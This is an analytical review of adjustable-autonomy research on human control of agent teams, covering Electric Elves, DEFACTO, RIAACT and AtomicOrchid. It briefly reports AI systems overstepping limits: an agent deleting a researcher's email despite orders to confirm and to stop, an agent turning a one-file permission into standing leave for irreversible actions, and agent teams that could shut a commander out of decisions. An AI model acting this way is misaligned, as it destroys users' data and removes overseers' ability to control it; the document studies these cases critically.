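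The software decides who does what as reports come in. For each goal, it adds up the skills that the remaining tasks need, keeps the smallest group that has them, and releases everyone else to their next goal. If two groups are equally small, it keeps the one with the more common skills, so that specialists with rare skills stay free. When a survey finds no damage at a site, the repair team skips that site.

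In three field exercises, the team with this system outscored a team that used only radios by 26%, 26% and 24%. The radio team was well prepared, with a week's training and coaching from a retired Marine commander. A third team, which had tablets with different software, scored below the radio team, so the equipment alone does not explain the gap. But there was only one team of each kind, so differences between the people may account for some of the gap.

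Maheswaran and colleagues used simulations to test how much the strategy mattered. Their simulations of the strategies used in the field came within 4% of the real scores. Simpler strategies, in which fixed subteams cleared one site after another, did worse than these. But in two of the exercises, where the order of the work mattered little, some of the simple strategies would still have beaten the radio team because they could be carried out faster. The radio team's plans were more sophisticated, but its commanders had kept people on hold while they handled other calls, and had sometimes sent them to sites that no longer needed them. In the third exercise, which depended mostly on rescues, no simple strategy would have won, because the teams emptied each site before moving on and missed deadlines elsewhere.

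Users who write such a strategy have a good deal of control before the exercise but little during it, because the system could not accept a revised strategy once the exercise had begun. Even beforehand, they have less control than it seems, because people found it hard to predict how the threads would unfold together, although each is easy to read, and one simulation took 20 minutes.

### Commands that change what the agents aim for

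Wu, Zilberstein and Jennings (2020), in *Multi-Agent Planning with High-Level Human Guidance*, let an operator redirect a team during the run, using a menu of commands prepared in advance. They started from the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, an MDP for several agents that share a reward but each see only part of the situation. Their extension adds a set of commands *C* and makes the reward depend on the current command *c*, as R(s, c, a), where *a* is the agents' joint action. The policy of agent *i* then maps its history of observations and actions, together with the command, to its next action:

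qᵢ : Hᵢ × C → Aᵢ.

A command changes the agents' rewards for actions but not the actions' effects. For two robots in a room with boxes, the command "push the large box" sets a reward of 100 for pushing that box and a penalty of 100 for pushing another. The computer plans for every command beforehand, so the robots can switch plans together without negotiating. This requires predicting the operator's next command. Wu and colleagues either assumed that the operator would keep the current command or learned a model from the logs of earlier operators.

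Thirty people guided simulated robots in two small grid worlds, each with something that only the operator could see. In the box world, an animal might be trapped behind one of the boxes. The robots injured it in 87.1% of runs without guidance, 0.7% with the learned model and a command at every step, and 35.5% when operators could give a command only every seventh step. In the other world, the robots had to meet at a corner, and the operator could see whether one corner had become worth a hundred times as much as the others. The average score was 25 without guidance, 190 with a command at every step, and 154 with a command every seventh step.

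Some improvement was almost certain, because the experimenters had hidden the decisive fact from the robots. The results with delay are more informative. Occasional commands kept most of their value when the operator was pointing towards a reward, but much less of it when a single wrong push caused the damage.

### A price in the objective or a guarantee outside it

A robot in this system loses 100 points for disobeying a command, and it will disobey if it expects to gain more than that. An Electric Elves agent cannot break a user's constraint for any gain, because its planner discards every policy that violates the constraint. Designers can therefore implement user control either as a penalty that the planner weighs against expected gains or as a constraint that every policy must satisfy.

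One reason for a guarantee is that the designer may have misjudged how well Ana decides or how much she minds when others decide for her, which would make the utilities wrong. A rule protects her without anyone having to estimate these things. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, add that small changes to an objective can cause large changes in behaviour, and that a single number combines things that have no common measure. These are good reasons to doubt the utilities, but they don't show that Ana's rule is right. If she overestimates how quickly she answers, her rule will include that mistake.

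The next premise is that the harm from waiting can outweigh any fixed penalty for deciding without the user. In the earlier example, Ana's decision is worth 10 and the agent's 6, she replies after five minutes on average, and waiting *t* minutes reduces the team's utility by 0.1t². Suppose the designer penalizes the agent by 5 for deciding without her. It then waits nine minutes for her instead of four, and she has an 83% chance of replying in time. In a large meeting where waiting does ten times as much harm, the agent waits only 54 seconds under the same penalty, and she has a 16% chance of replying in time. To restore the nine-minute wait, the designer would have to raise the penalty from 5 to 86.

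In a model with fixed rewards and finitely many policies, a large enough penalty works like a ban. It must exceed the most that the agent could gain by breaking the rule, divided by the smallest non-zero chance of a breach under any policy. If the gain is at most 10 and the smallest chance is 1%, a penalty above 1,000 is enough. But the designer has to know both numbers, and a larger meeting changes them, so a penalty that is set once may stop working as a ban when the stakes grow. The infinite penalty for a fourth postponement in Electric Elves avoids this problem, but it is really a guarantee expressed as a penalty.

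Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that when a requirement in neural network training is replaced with a penalty, sometimes no penalty weight gives the required result. Suppose we want the smallest value of cos x for x between 0 and π/2, with sin x at most ½. The answer is x = π/6. If we instead minimise cos x + c · sin x, any weight *c* below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the requirement, and any weight above 1 gives x = 0, which is far stricter than necessary. No value of *c* gives π/6. Ana would have the same trouble if she wanted her agent to decide alone in at most half of a series of identical meetings. As the penalty for deciding alone rises, a fixed policy jumps from deciding all of them alone to deciding none.

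They also argue that a stated limit makes developers easier to hold accountable. Anyone can check whether a system meets the limit, but a developer who lowers a weight relaxes the requirement while appearing only to tune the system. Ramirez and colleagues accept weights for soft preferences, so their argument supports a guarantee only for the decisions that Ana regards as hers to make.

The planner in Electric Elves could prove that its policy kept the rules, but writing a rule into a language-model agent's instructions does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. Models often follow such rules. In one test in *DelegationBench* (2026), five families of models acted without the required approval in only 2 of 600 cases. But Yan recounts that an agent began deleting a safety researcher's email even though she had told it to confirm before acting, and it did not stop when she told it to.

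Software outside the model can enforce the rule instead. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule consists of a triggering event, a condition and a response, such as requiring the user's confirmation for a payment above a set amount. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checks each proposed action against formal rules before the agent can carry it out. One such rule is that the agent must identify a customer before opening an order. In customer-service tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance with the rules rose from 77.4% to 100%, and GPT-5's from 83.7% to 100%. Both also completed more tasks, by about four percentage points, because they were not optimal planners and the rules corrected some of their mistakes. If a planner already finds the best policy, adding a rule cannot increase expected value by the planner's own estimate.

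The argument against guaranteeing a user's rule is that it can also bind the rest of the team. Ana's agent acts in an activity she shares with four other people, and they have to wait in the meeting room while her rule applies, but she doesn't. The planner ranks the rule above expected value and counts their waiting time only as part of expected value, so the agent follows the rule however much time they lose.

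Each of these steps holds for the constraint language as Scerri and colleagues built it. But the conclusion that one user can burden the others without limit is true only for some rules. A ban on noon meetings removes just one hour of the day, whereas a ban on deciding without Ana can delay a decision indefinitely if she doesn't respond.

### A user who demands to be asked and does not answer

Suppose Ana forbids her agent to decide anything about her meetings without her, then leaves her phone in a drawer. With the penalty of 5, the agent waits nine minutes and then decides, by which time the harm to the team is 8.1. With the guarantee, it keeps waiting to protect a power that Ana is not using. After an hour, the harm is 360 and still rising.

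The penalty works better than the rule here only because it lets the agent treat the user's silence as permission. The user most needs the rule when she hasn't seen the question and the agent is about to cancel an important meeting by mistake.

The effect of Ana's wish to be consulted depends on how she writes it. Users could enter a rule on the form that made the agent ask five minutes before a meeting. The agent satisfies this rule by asking, and may act later if no reply comes. If Ana instead forbids every action except asking until she has replied, the agent stays blocked for as long as she doesn't reply. She could also try to require that the state "Ana has replied" occur. No policy can guarantee this, so all policies fail the requirement equally and the planner chooses between them by expected reward, as if she had written nothing. Few users would foresee these differences from the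 form.

A narrower prohibition avoids both results. If Ana forbids the agent only from cancelling without her, it can still tell the others to start instead of waiting, and she keeps control of the decision that would be hardest to undo. A guarantee is much easier to justify in a team if it always leaves the agent at least one action that lets the others carry on.

### Expiry times, limits and warnings

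A rule that requires asking the user first can expire. If Ana's rule expires after ten minutes without a reply, the expected value to the team is 6.49, compared with 7.25 for the best time limit and 5 for a rule that never expires. With the ten-minute rule, she has an 86% chance of making the decision herself, and if she never answers, waiting reduces the value by 10 before it ends. Unlike a time limit that a planner calculates from prices, this one doesn't shrink when more people come to the meeting, so Ana knows how long she has to reply.

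Permissions also need an expiry date. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes a user who told an agent to delete a file without checking first. The agent saved this as a standing preference for acting without confirmation, "even for irreversible actions". An expiry date would have limited the damage, but restricting the permission to the one file the user was talking about would have prevented it.

Another repair is to limit rules that bind other people. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), an early proposal for ranking rules, shows how. It imagines a software agent that frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files, and gives the agent rules of two strengths. A "dont-disturb" rule, such as never deleting a file without a backup, overrides the user's orders, so the agent must make the backup first or refuse. The agent may break a "restore" rule, such as compressing files again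 after reading them, if it cannot otherwise carry out an order.

A team could rank its members' rules in the same way. Ana's rule "never volunteer me for a talk" mainly affects her and could be absolute, while "ask me before moving a meeting" could be overridden once her colleagues' combined waiting time reached a set limit. The group probably has to agree on the ranking together, because members who ranked their own rules would each have a reason to call them absolute.

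Before the user saves a rule, the form could also show how much it would reduce the team's expected value. Svegliato and colleagues define a suitable measure, the "price of morality", as the largest loss of expected value in any state when the planner must obey the rule. The largest loss matters because a rule's initial loss can be much smaller. When the agent first asks, Ana's rule without expiry reduces the team's expected value by 2.25, which she might accept. After half an hour of silence, the loss is 31, even if she is still as likely as ever to reply in the next few minutes.

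Wu and colleagues built a warning of this kind into their system. After the operator chose a command, the software computed its own choice and, if the two differed, prompted the operator to confirm or change the command. It could also show the difference in expected value. The prompt came after the operator's choice to avoid biasing it, and the operator made the final decision. Many operators did not notice that the robots had returned to their starting positions until the prompt appeared.

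But the model behind those values did not include trapped animals, so the software could advise against a command that was protecting one. A warning about Ana's rule has the same weakness if it relies on the designer's utilities, since she may have written the rule because she doubted them. Telling her that four colleagues will have to wait until she answers avoids this problem, because she can judge for herself how much the wait matters.

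## DEFACTO: a fire commander directing a team of agents

In Electric Elves, each agent had one user and planned one decision at a time. During a large fire, one commander may have to direct a team of agents with many decisions pending at once. Schurr, Marecki and colleagues built DEFACTO to test whether transfer-of-control strategies also work in that case (*The Future of Disaster Response*, 2005).

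DEFACTO simulates fires that start in several buildings and spread to their neighbours. Each fire engine has a proxy, a program that represents it in the team. The proxies can divide the fires among themselves or hand an allocation to a person playing the incident commander. The commander sees a map and a list of the fires the agents have handed over, and chooses which engines to send. The researchers also intended the system for training. According to *The DEFACTO System* (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, 2005), the Los Angeles Fire Department trained its commanders with a projected image of the disaster and took other firefighters off duty to act out the scenario.

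### Strategies for a whole team

DEFACTO added strategies in which the agents act together as a team, written A_T, and the researchers compared four.

| Strategy | Who allocates the engines |
|---|---|
| A_T | The agent team keeps every decision |
| H | The commander receives every decision immediately |
| AH | Each agent acts individually and passes the commander any task it cannot perform at once |
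| A_T H | Each task goes through the whole team first, and reaches the commander only if the team cannot deal with it |

The last two differ in how much work reaches the commander. Under AH, a busy agent passes its fire directly to the commander, even if a nearby engine is idle. Under A_T H, the fire goes to that other engine first, and the commander hears only about fires that no agent can take.

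### Why the team alone overtakes the commander

Schurr and colleagues adapted the expected-utility model from Electric Elves to *n* identical agents with *D* tasks. Each agent finishes one task per time step with quality *q*, and the team loses one point per step for every unfinished task. If the agents keep all the decisions for *T* steps, their expected utility is

EU(A_T) = Σ_{t=1}^{T} [ n·q − (D − n·t) ].

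The commander makes better decisions, of quality q_H, but only begins at step t_H. The key assumption is that one person can effectively direct only *m* of the *n* agents. As the team grows, *m* rises towards a limit *B* that it never reaches. Under H, the expected utility is

EU(H) = Σ_{t=t_H}^{T} [ m·q_H − (D − m·(t − t_H)) ] − D·(t_H − 1).

Both formulas subtract *D* in each of the *T* steps, so that loss cancels when we compare them. This leaves *n·a* for the team and *m·h* for the commander, where *a* is the value each agent adds when the team directs itself and *h* is the value it adds under the commander's direction. As more agents join, *n·a* keeps growing but *m·h* stays below *B·h*, so the team alone must be ahead by the time *n* reaches *B·h/a*.

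Suppose an agent adds three times as much value under the commander's direction as it does otherwise, and the commander's limit, B, is four agents. One formula for *m* that meets the researchers' conditions is m = n·B/(n + B). With four agents, the commander effectively directs two, for a value of 6 against 4 for the team alone. The values are 7.2 and 6 with six agents, 8 and 8 with eight, and 8.6 and 10 with ten. A more skilful commander, or one who could direct more agents, would stay ahead for longer, but the team alone would eventually overtake either.

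This depends on what the other agents do in the meantime. In the formula for H, an agent contributes nothing if the commander does not get to it. The formula for A_T H likewise counts only the commander's *m* agents after the hand-over. A designer could avoid much of the loss by letting agents without orders continue on their own. So the model shows only that a large team is better off without a commander who must approve everything, not that it is better off with no commander.

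### Three commanders and 81 runs

Three volunteers commanded teams of 4, 6 or 10 fire engines. Each volunteer played every combination of team size and human strategy (H, AH and A_T H) three times, for 27 runs of 15 minutes. All runs started with the same fires. The researchers counted the buildings saved and compared the averages with those of the agents alone.

With four engines, the strategies involving a person saved more buildings than the agents alone, which saved about 50. With ten engines, the agents alone saved more than any strategy involving subject 1 or subject 3. Some of the same researchers had concluded from an earlier prototype that human involvement always helped. For subjects 2 and 3, going from four to six engines lowered the number of buildings saved under AH and A_T H, although the agents alone improved with every added engine. No strategy was best throughout. A_T H beat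 H for all three subjects at four engines, but AH sometimes beat A_T H, so consulting the whole team first was not always an advantage.

The model cannot produce a drop in performance between four and six engines. It holds the quality of the commander's decisions constant and lets *m* grow with the team, so extra engines should help a little or not at all. *The Future of Disaster Response* does not explain the drop. *The DEFACTO System* looks for a cause in the number of orders each subject gave.

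| Subject | H, with 4 / 6 / 10 engines | AH, with 4 / 6 / 10 engines | A_T H, with 4 / 6 / 10 engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 / 92 / 154 | 118 / 128 / 132 | 104 / 83 / 64 |
| 2 | 138 / 129 / 180 | 146 / 144 / 72 | 109 / 120 / 38 |
| 3 | 117 / 132 / 152 | 133 / 136 / 97 | 116 / 58 / 57 |

They conclude that the subjects gave about as many orders with six engines as with four, but sent fewer engines to each fire. In this simulator, several engines put out a fire faster and more reliably than one, so spreading them thinly lowers the quality of the allocation. This is a plausible cause of the drop, but it doesn't explain why people spread their engines thinly with six and recovered with ten. It also doesn't fit Subject 3, who gave only half as many orders under A_T H with six engines as with four, which could account for part of that subject's drop without any change in quality.

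The H column gives some support for a limit. When the number of engines rose 150%, from four to ten, the subjects gave only 30% to 69% more orders.

The experiment, with three subjects and three runs per point, was too small to establish where the team alone overtakes a typical commander. Practice may also have affected the results, because each subject fought the same fires 27 times. The finding that a person can lower a team's result has better support, since some reliable cases are enough to show it and it appeared in more than one subject. The finding that two extra engines can do harm is based on two subjects and a dip in results that the researchers had not predicted.

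The subjects also worked with less information than DEFACTO could provide. Its three-dimensional view lets the commander move through the streets, but the researchers left it out of this experiment to isolate the effect of the strategies. In a separate test, they showed 20 people a map of two burning buildings and asked them to allocate engines. When the same people then saw the scene in three dimensions, 90 percent changed their allocation. The test did not measure whether the new allocations were better, but it suggests that the quality of a commander's decisions depends partly on the display, so a low score may be due to the map rather than the person.

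Schurr and colleagues propose choosing a strategy for each commander by first trying H with a small team, say four engines, and comparing the result with what the agents achieve alone. A better commander could then keep a role in a larger team. The trial would need more than three runs to be fair. Later systems estimate an operator's skill during the work.

### How many agents one person can direct

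In research on human control of robots, "fan-out" is the number of robots that one person can manage. In the simplest case, the person attends to each robot in turn. If each robot needs ten seconds of attention and can then work alone for forty, the person can keep at most five busy.

However, people do not always control robots one at a time. In *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007), 23 people guided three simulated robots to goals in a maze. In the most complex mazes, people who had to steer at least two of the robots by hand did better than a model of one-at-a-time control predicted. They stopped guiding each robot to its own goal and instead spread the robots across the maze, steered whichever one was near a goal and ignored goals far from any robot. The limit *B* in DEFACTO's model can therefore vary for the same person, depending on what they try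 to control.

In another of their experiments, 30 people planned routes for three robots that had to arrive at different places at coordinated times. Some versions of the display let them trade off arrival times or risk for the team, and one let them alter an individual robot's path. This more detailed control was harder work and produced riskier plans for the team, even though the software adjusted the other robots' paths automatically.

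A much larger field test used the same principle. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied commanders in exercises run by the US defence research agency DARPA at army urban training sites. The design called for one operator and up to 250 vehicles, and the fleet for the final exercise had 183, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). Adams told Oregon State University that no single person could drive so many vehicles. The commanders instead chose a "play", a prepared manoeuvre for a group of vehicles, and adjusted it slightly. Adams explains in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that their estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that they completed their missions.

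One person can direct more than 100 vehicles if the software makes most of the decisions about each of them. The commander chooses which play to run but cannot practically control which drone takes which street. DEFACTO's commanders reached their limit with far fewer engines because they had to allocate them to individual fires.

Supervising at a distance makes mistakes harder to catch. In a third experiment by Goodrich and colleagues, people took longer to notice that a robot had stopped if the robot could follow a route by itself, unless an alarm sounded. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reviews other research, some from as early as 1995, with a similar result. More automation improves routine performance and often lowers workload, but people detect failures later and need time to work out what is happening before they can intervene.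 Oversight also gets worse when one operator must monitor several agents under time pressure.

With language-model agents, the problem now arises in office work, where one person may run several agents at once. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model a person who is available only some of the time and can answer at most one question per period. An agent that lacks information can search old records for it, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. It can also search while its question is waiting, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. They prove that no rule based only on each agent's own situation is always optimal.

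An invented example shows why. The person answers one question an hour. Agent A has an urgent task that adds a penalty of 5 for every hour it remains unfinished, but A can work for two hours before it needs an answer. Agent B has a task that adds a penalty of 2 an hour, and can do nothing without an answer. The person should answer B first, for a total penalty of 12 instead of 14, because waiting an hour for an answer doesn't delay A. If a second agent is in the same situation as A, answering B first raises the total to 27, because one of the urgent tasks finishes an hour late. Answering both urgent questions first gives a total of 26, so the person should now answer B last, even though neither A nor B has changed.

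Wang and colleagues propose a method that calculates the cost of each task alone and of each pair of tasks together. The difference between a pair's cost and the cost of its tasks alone is the delay that the two tasks cause each other by sharing the person. The method uses these differences to estimate the cost for the whole group. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18–31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. It also had the lowest average cost in a test with language-model agents that handled purchases.

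These results support coordinating requests across a team, which was the idea behind A_T H. But Wang and colleagues assume that a person's answer is always correct, and their central controller chooses which question the person answers next. In an office, a manager may want to keep control of that choice.

### RIAACT: what to do when the agents disagree

DEFACTO's results gave its designers reason to doubt that agents should carry out every order. A commander may understand the disaster as a whole and still not know that a particular engine is stuck behind a collapsed wall. *RIAACT* (Resolving Inconsistencies with Adjustable Autonomy in Continuous Time; Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) dropped the assumption that human decisions are correct and let agents object to them. It describes each team decision by one of seven states.

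| State | Situation | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Aa | The agents have the decision | They decide, or transfer it to the person |
| Ha | The person has the decision | They decide, or transfer it to the agents |
| Adc | The agents have decided and the person agrees | Execute |
| Adi | The agents have decided and the person disagrees | Execute or resolve |
| Hdc | The person has decided and the agents raise no objection | Execute |
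| Hdi | The person has decided and the agents expect a substantially worse result | Execute or resolve |
| Finish | The team has carried out the decision | None |

"Resolve" is an attempt to settle the disagreement. If it succeeds, the decision moves to the agreement state, which has a higher reward. The model doesn't specify how the two sides settle it. Any agent that detects a problem can start the process, but it acts for the whole team, so the commander doesn't receive the same objection from six fire engines. If the agents know too little to judge an order, they count as agreeing with it.

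Every action takes an uncertain amount of time, and the team earns a reward only if it finishes before a deadline. An ordinary Markov decision process, like the one in Electric Elves, would need a separate copy of each state for every small interval of time. RIAACT instead uses a time-dependent Markov decision process, in which the value of each state is a continuous function of the time left. The computer compares these functions for the available actions to find when the best action changes.

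In the main example, a person takes three seconds on average to decide and the agents half a second. The person's decisions are better on average, but a decision that misses the deadline is worth nothing. If the person has control and more than 3.6 seconds remain, they should decide. With less time, the decision should go back to the agents. If the agents have control, they should transfer the decision to the person only if more than 3.9 seconds remain. The extra 0.3 seconds covers part of the time the transfer takes.

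Resolving a disagreement takes longer, nine seconds on average with a standard deviation of five. If the agents have decided and the person objects, the best policy is to try to resolve the disagreement only if at least 14.8 seconds remain. This threshold follows roughly from the number of buildings saved in each case. The agents' decision saves 5 buildings if the team carries it out over the person's objection and 6 if both sides agree, while a discussion that overruns the deadline saves none. A discussion is therefore worth starting only if the chance of finishing in time is at least five in six, which requires about 14.4 seconds, including half a second to carry out the result.

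When the person gives an order that the agents object to, the reward is 7.5 buildings. The 2008 paper gives 6 for an order that both sides accept, which must be a misprint, because resolving a disagreement would then lower the reward. The researchers' 2009 follow-up gives 10. With that value, a discussion needs only a 75% chance of finishing in time, and the same calculation puts the limit at about 13 seconds.

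The 14.8-second rule is strict partly because the agents cannot break off a discussion once it has started. In the follow-up, *Improving Adjustable Autonomy Strategies for Time-Critical Domains*, Schurr, Marecki and Tambe extended the model so that an action can be interrupted at any moment. Trying to settle a disagreement is then less risky, because the team can still fall back on the existing decision if time runs short.

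### The test with a simulated commander

Schurr, Marecki and Tambe tested the 2008 version of RIAACT in DEFACTO with six fire engines. A simulated commander had given an order that the agents objected to, and 8.7 seconds remained before the fires spread out of control. They compared RIAACT with two fixed rules, always accepting the order and always rejecting it, across 50 runs. RIAACT saved more buildings than either rule, but its lead shrank as discussions took longer.

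The paper reports a statistically significant difference (p = 0.016) even when discussions lasted 12 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of two seconds. This is puzzling because only about one in 20 such discussions would end within 8.7 seconds. If the agents had instead carried out the order immediately, they would have done the same as under the rule of always accepting. The paper does not specify which fixed rule the significance test used, so the result may reflect an advantage over always rejecting.

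The test also assumed that an objection from the agents had a 50% chance of being useful, which is the most favourable assumption for resolving disagreements, at least when both kinds of mistake are equally serious. Suppose that following the wrong side loses four buildings. If objections are useful half the time, always accepting the order and always rejecting it each lose two buildings on average, and a discussion that reveals who is right can save those two. If objections are useful 90% of the time, always rejecting the order loses only 0.4 buildings on average, so a discussion can save no more than that. The same limit applies if only 10% are useful, because always accepting the order then loses only 0.4 buildings on average.

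The simulated commander made 50 comparable runs possible, but real people may react to objections in ways the model leaves out. A tired commander might give in to a mistaken objection, or start to ignore all objections after several false alarms. In the model, a successful resolution always improves the result.

### Who may shut the commander out

In *The Future of Disaster Response*, the agent team can limit the commander's involvement and "in extreme cases exclude humans from the loop". A shorter paper on the system, *The DEFACTO System for Human Omnipresence to Coordinate Agent Teams* (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, 2005), concludes that the team should be able to select its strategy "autonomously", which would let the agents determine whether the commander makes the decisions.

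This is defensible because a commander who is falling behind may be too busy to notice, and buildings burn in the meantime. If the agents had to ask permission before taking over, the request would wait with the rest of the commander's unfinished work.

But the agents' choice would depend on an estimate of the commander's skill, and the experiment shows how uncertain that estimate can be, since a commander might do poorly with six engines and better with ten. Once the agents exclude the commander, they also stop getting evidence that could correct a wrong estimate. If they later need the commander's help, the commander will have lost track of the situation.

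The same researchers also write that there are decisions that "for moral or political reasons, humans must be allowed to make". Their utility function has no term for this. It compares strategies by the tasks completed and the quality of the work, so it can recommend leaving such a decision to the agents alone. Choosing which of two neighbourhoods to protect first is probably one of these decisions, because residents can hold a fire chief responsible for it and the number of buildings saved doesn't determine whether the choice was fair.

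The commander may not be the person with the strongest claim to a decision. Schurr and colleagues give the example of a rescue from a burning building, where the firefighter who would have to go in should decide whether to accept the task. Strategy H would give this decision to the commander, so a designer would have to reserve it for the firefighter with a constraint like the ones in Electric Elves.

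A fire department could draw up such a list before any fire starts and let the agents choose their own strategy for everything else. The list would have to be short, because if it covered every allocation, the commander would be back to strategy H and would reach only some of the engines. If only a few decisions are reserved, one person has a realistic chance of making them all, but the department must still choose what the agents do if the commander doesn't answer.

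RIAACT gives the agents less power over the commander in one respect. Once the commander has given an order, the agents can carry it out or dispute it, but the model has no action that lets them replace it with their own. The commander can still lose a decision in two ways. If they have not decided by 3.6 seconds before the deadline, the policy transfers control to the agents. If the agents dispute an order and the discussion runs past the deadline, the order is never carried out.

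## AtomicOrchid: rescuers who could refuse the planner's assignments

DEFACTO's fire engines were simulated, so there were no human crews to refuse its planner's assignments. In AtomicOrchid, a game that researchers ran on a British university campus, people played the rescuers. A planning agent told them where to go and with whom, and they could refuse. *Human-Agent Collaboration for Disaster Response* (Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues, 2016) used the game to study how people respond when software directs them.

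In the game, a satellite carrying radioactive fuel has crashed in a suburb. Eight players have 30 minutes to carry casualties, animals, fuel and supplies out of an area 400 metres across before a radioactive cloud covers it. The cloud and the targets exist only on screens, but the players have to cover the ground on foot. There are two medics, two firefighters, two soldiers and two transporters, and every target needs a particular pair of roles, such as a medic and a firefighter for casualties or a soldier and a firefighter for fuel. Inside the cloud, players lose up to two of their 100 health points a second, so the densest part kills a player in under a minute. Players' phones show the radiation only where they stand, while the commander at headquarters sees the whole cloud.

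The planner sends each player a target and a partner, and the player taps to accept or reject the assignment. The commander can look up any assignment and send text messages, but cannot change the plan on the screen.

### How a refusal becomes a constraint

The planner uses a multi-agent Markov decision process, in which each action combines one action for every player. With eight players and 17 targets on a grid of 50 by 55 squares, there are more than 2 × 10⁴⁰⁰ states, far too many to solve exactly. The planner therefore first assigns players to targets, then computes each player's route around the cloud.

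For every target *j* and every pair *C* with the right roles, it simulates the rescue a number of times. Each simulation counts the reward for the rescue and an estimate of what the team could still achieve afterwards. The average is the pair's value for that target, v(C, j). The planner then solves

maximise Σ x(C, j) · v(C, j),

where x(C, j) is 1 if the pair gets the target and 0 if it does not. Each target can go to at most one pair, and each player can have at most one target. In a simulated test, this planner completed 71% of the tasks and kept every player alive. A version that ignored later tasks completed 65%, and only a quarter of its players survived.

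When a player refuses a target, the planner deletes every pair containing that player from the list for that target and solves the problem again. It also replans whenever a pair brings a target to safety. *Social Implications of Agent-based Planning Support for Human Teams* (Jiang, Fischer and colleagues, 2014) reports that a refusal expires after one minute. By refusing, a player can add a constraint during the game for a reason nobody foresaw, whereas users of Electric Elves had to write their constraints in advance.

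Suppose a casualty and a fuel tank need rescuing. Maya and Omar are medics, Lena and Raj are firefighters, and Sam is a soldier. Suppose also that any plan in which Lena and Raj swap targets is worth less than the plans shown.

| Who refuses the casualty | Best remaining plan | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Maya and Lena take the casualty (10), Sam and Raj the fuel (8) | 18 |
| Maya | Omar and Lena take the casualty (9), Sam and Raj the fuel (8) | 17 |
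| Maya and Omar | Sam and Raj take the fuel (8) | 8 |

Maya's refusal lowers the value of the team's plan by only 1, because Omar can replace her. Omar's refusal then lowers it by another 9, because no medic is left for the casualty and Lena has nothing to do. If the team must rescue both targets, no feasible plan remains. Omar's reason may be as good as Maya's, and his phone doesn't show him that his refusal does nine times as much damage.

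Ramchurn and colleagues warn that refusals could leave the planner with no solution, and suggest that a person should encourage players to justify their refusals or make fewer of them. The one-minute limit also helps because both medics soon become available to the planner again, so the team loses the casualty only if the medics keep refusing or the cloud reaches the casualty first.

### Three sessions, one without the planner

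Ramchurn and colleagues recruited 24 people, mostly students, and ran three sessions with eight players each. In one session, the commander assigned the tasks by text message. In the other two, the planner assigned them and the commander supervised.

| | Without the planner | With the planner, first session | With the planner, second session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets rescued | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Average health at the end | 40 | 91 | 72 |
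| Lowest health of any player | 0 | 64 | 41 |

The article gives two figures for the number of targets. The players were told there were 20, but the description of the playing area lists 16, four of each kind. A later article by some of the same researchers reports that 71.8% of targets were rescued with the planner. That matches 23 out of 32, so 16 per session is probably right.

The teams with the planner did better on every measure, but only one session ran without it, so the comparison is weak evidence. Each session also had different players and a different member of the research team as commander, so the difference may be partly due to the people involved. In the session without the planner, the commander sent 43 assignments as free text on a channel that everyone read. The players discussed only 15 of them, and only two led to a rescue. The players organised the other six rescues themselves.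 The planner's assignments appeared on a separate screen with the partner, the target and a rough direction, which may account for some of the improvement. A fairer test would show a human commander's assignments on the same screen.

With the planner, the players accepted 24 assignments and completed 15 of them. They refused 11. For another 17, there was no reply or the two partners did not agree, but the players completed six of these anyway.

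All 11 refusals came when an assignment would have split up an existing pair or joined players who were far apart. The proposed partners were on average 86 metres apart in refused assignments and 12 metres apart in accepted ones. After nine of the refusals, the next plan let the players stay with their current partner, and after the other two they had to refuse again.

Jiang and colleagues count 51 assignments in the same two sessions and show that whether players followed them depended heavily on timing. Players followed 21 of the 23 that gave an existing pair its next target, five of the ten that told them to change partners after finishing a task, and only four of the 18 that interrupted a task. The planner kept walking distances short but had no penalty for breaking up a pair. Players who left a companion in the middle of a task had to explain themselves, and finding a new partner who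 was out of sight took time.

### Refusing, overriding and ignoring

A player who taps "reject" vetoes the assignment, which forces the planner to plan again. The planner can then look for someone else at once, but it makes a new plan for everybody, so a pair on the other side of the lake could lose its target because of a refusal it knew nothing about. About a quarter of the new plans followed a refusal. Interruption was also the main reason players refused, so one refusal could provoke the next. According to Jiang and colleagues, players did not seem aware of how their refusals affected others.

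The veto also did less than the players thought. It only kept a player away from the refused target for a minute. Some players expected it to put them back on their previous task, and others expected to get a new partner for the same target.

An override replaces the planner's decision with a person's. The commander checked the planner's assignments often and overrode them five times. In one case, the planner had calculated that the cloud would reach a target before the players could. The commander sent them anyway and they rescued it, because the planner had underestimated how fast they could run. This is the best argument for an override over a veto, which can block a bad assignment but not replace it.

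The commander had influence but not much control, because the players followed only five of the 16 messages about tasks. Overriding the planner by text message also did not change its calculations. In one exchange, headquarters told a pair that target 44 was out of reach. Four seconds later, the planner assigned one of them to target 44 again with a new partner, and the new pair decided to try. The team therefore had contradictory instructions and had to spend time working out which to follow.

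Players could also ignore an assignment without refusing it. This gives a person as much freedom as a veto, but it doesn't give the planner a constraint or prompt it to make a new plan. If Maya refuses the casualty, the team loses 1, but if she ignores the assignment, Lena may walk to the casualty and wait for a medic who isn't coming, and the team could lose the full 10. In a similar case in the trial, one player did not reply to a distant partner's message and was slow to leave the group she was with. By the time the two met, the planner had given the partner another task.

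Unanswered assignments are also hard to interpret, because the players completed some they never accepted. A planner that treated every unanswered assignment as a refusal would have taken people off rescues they were already carrying out.

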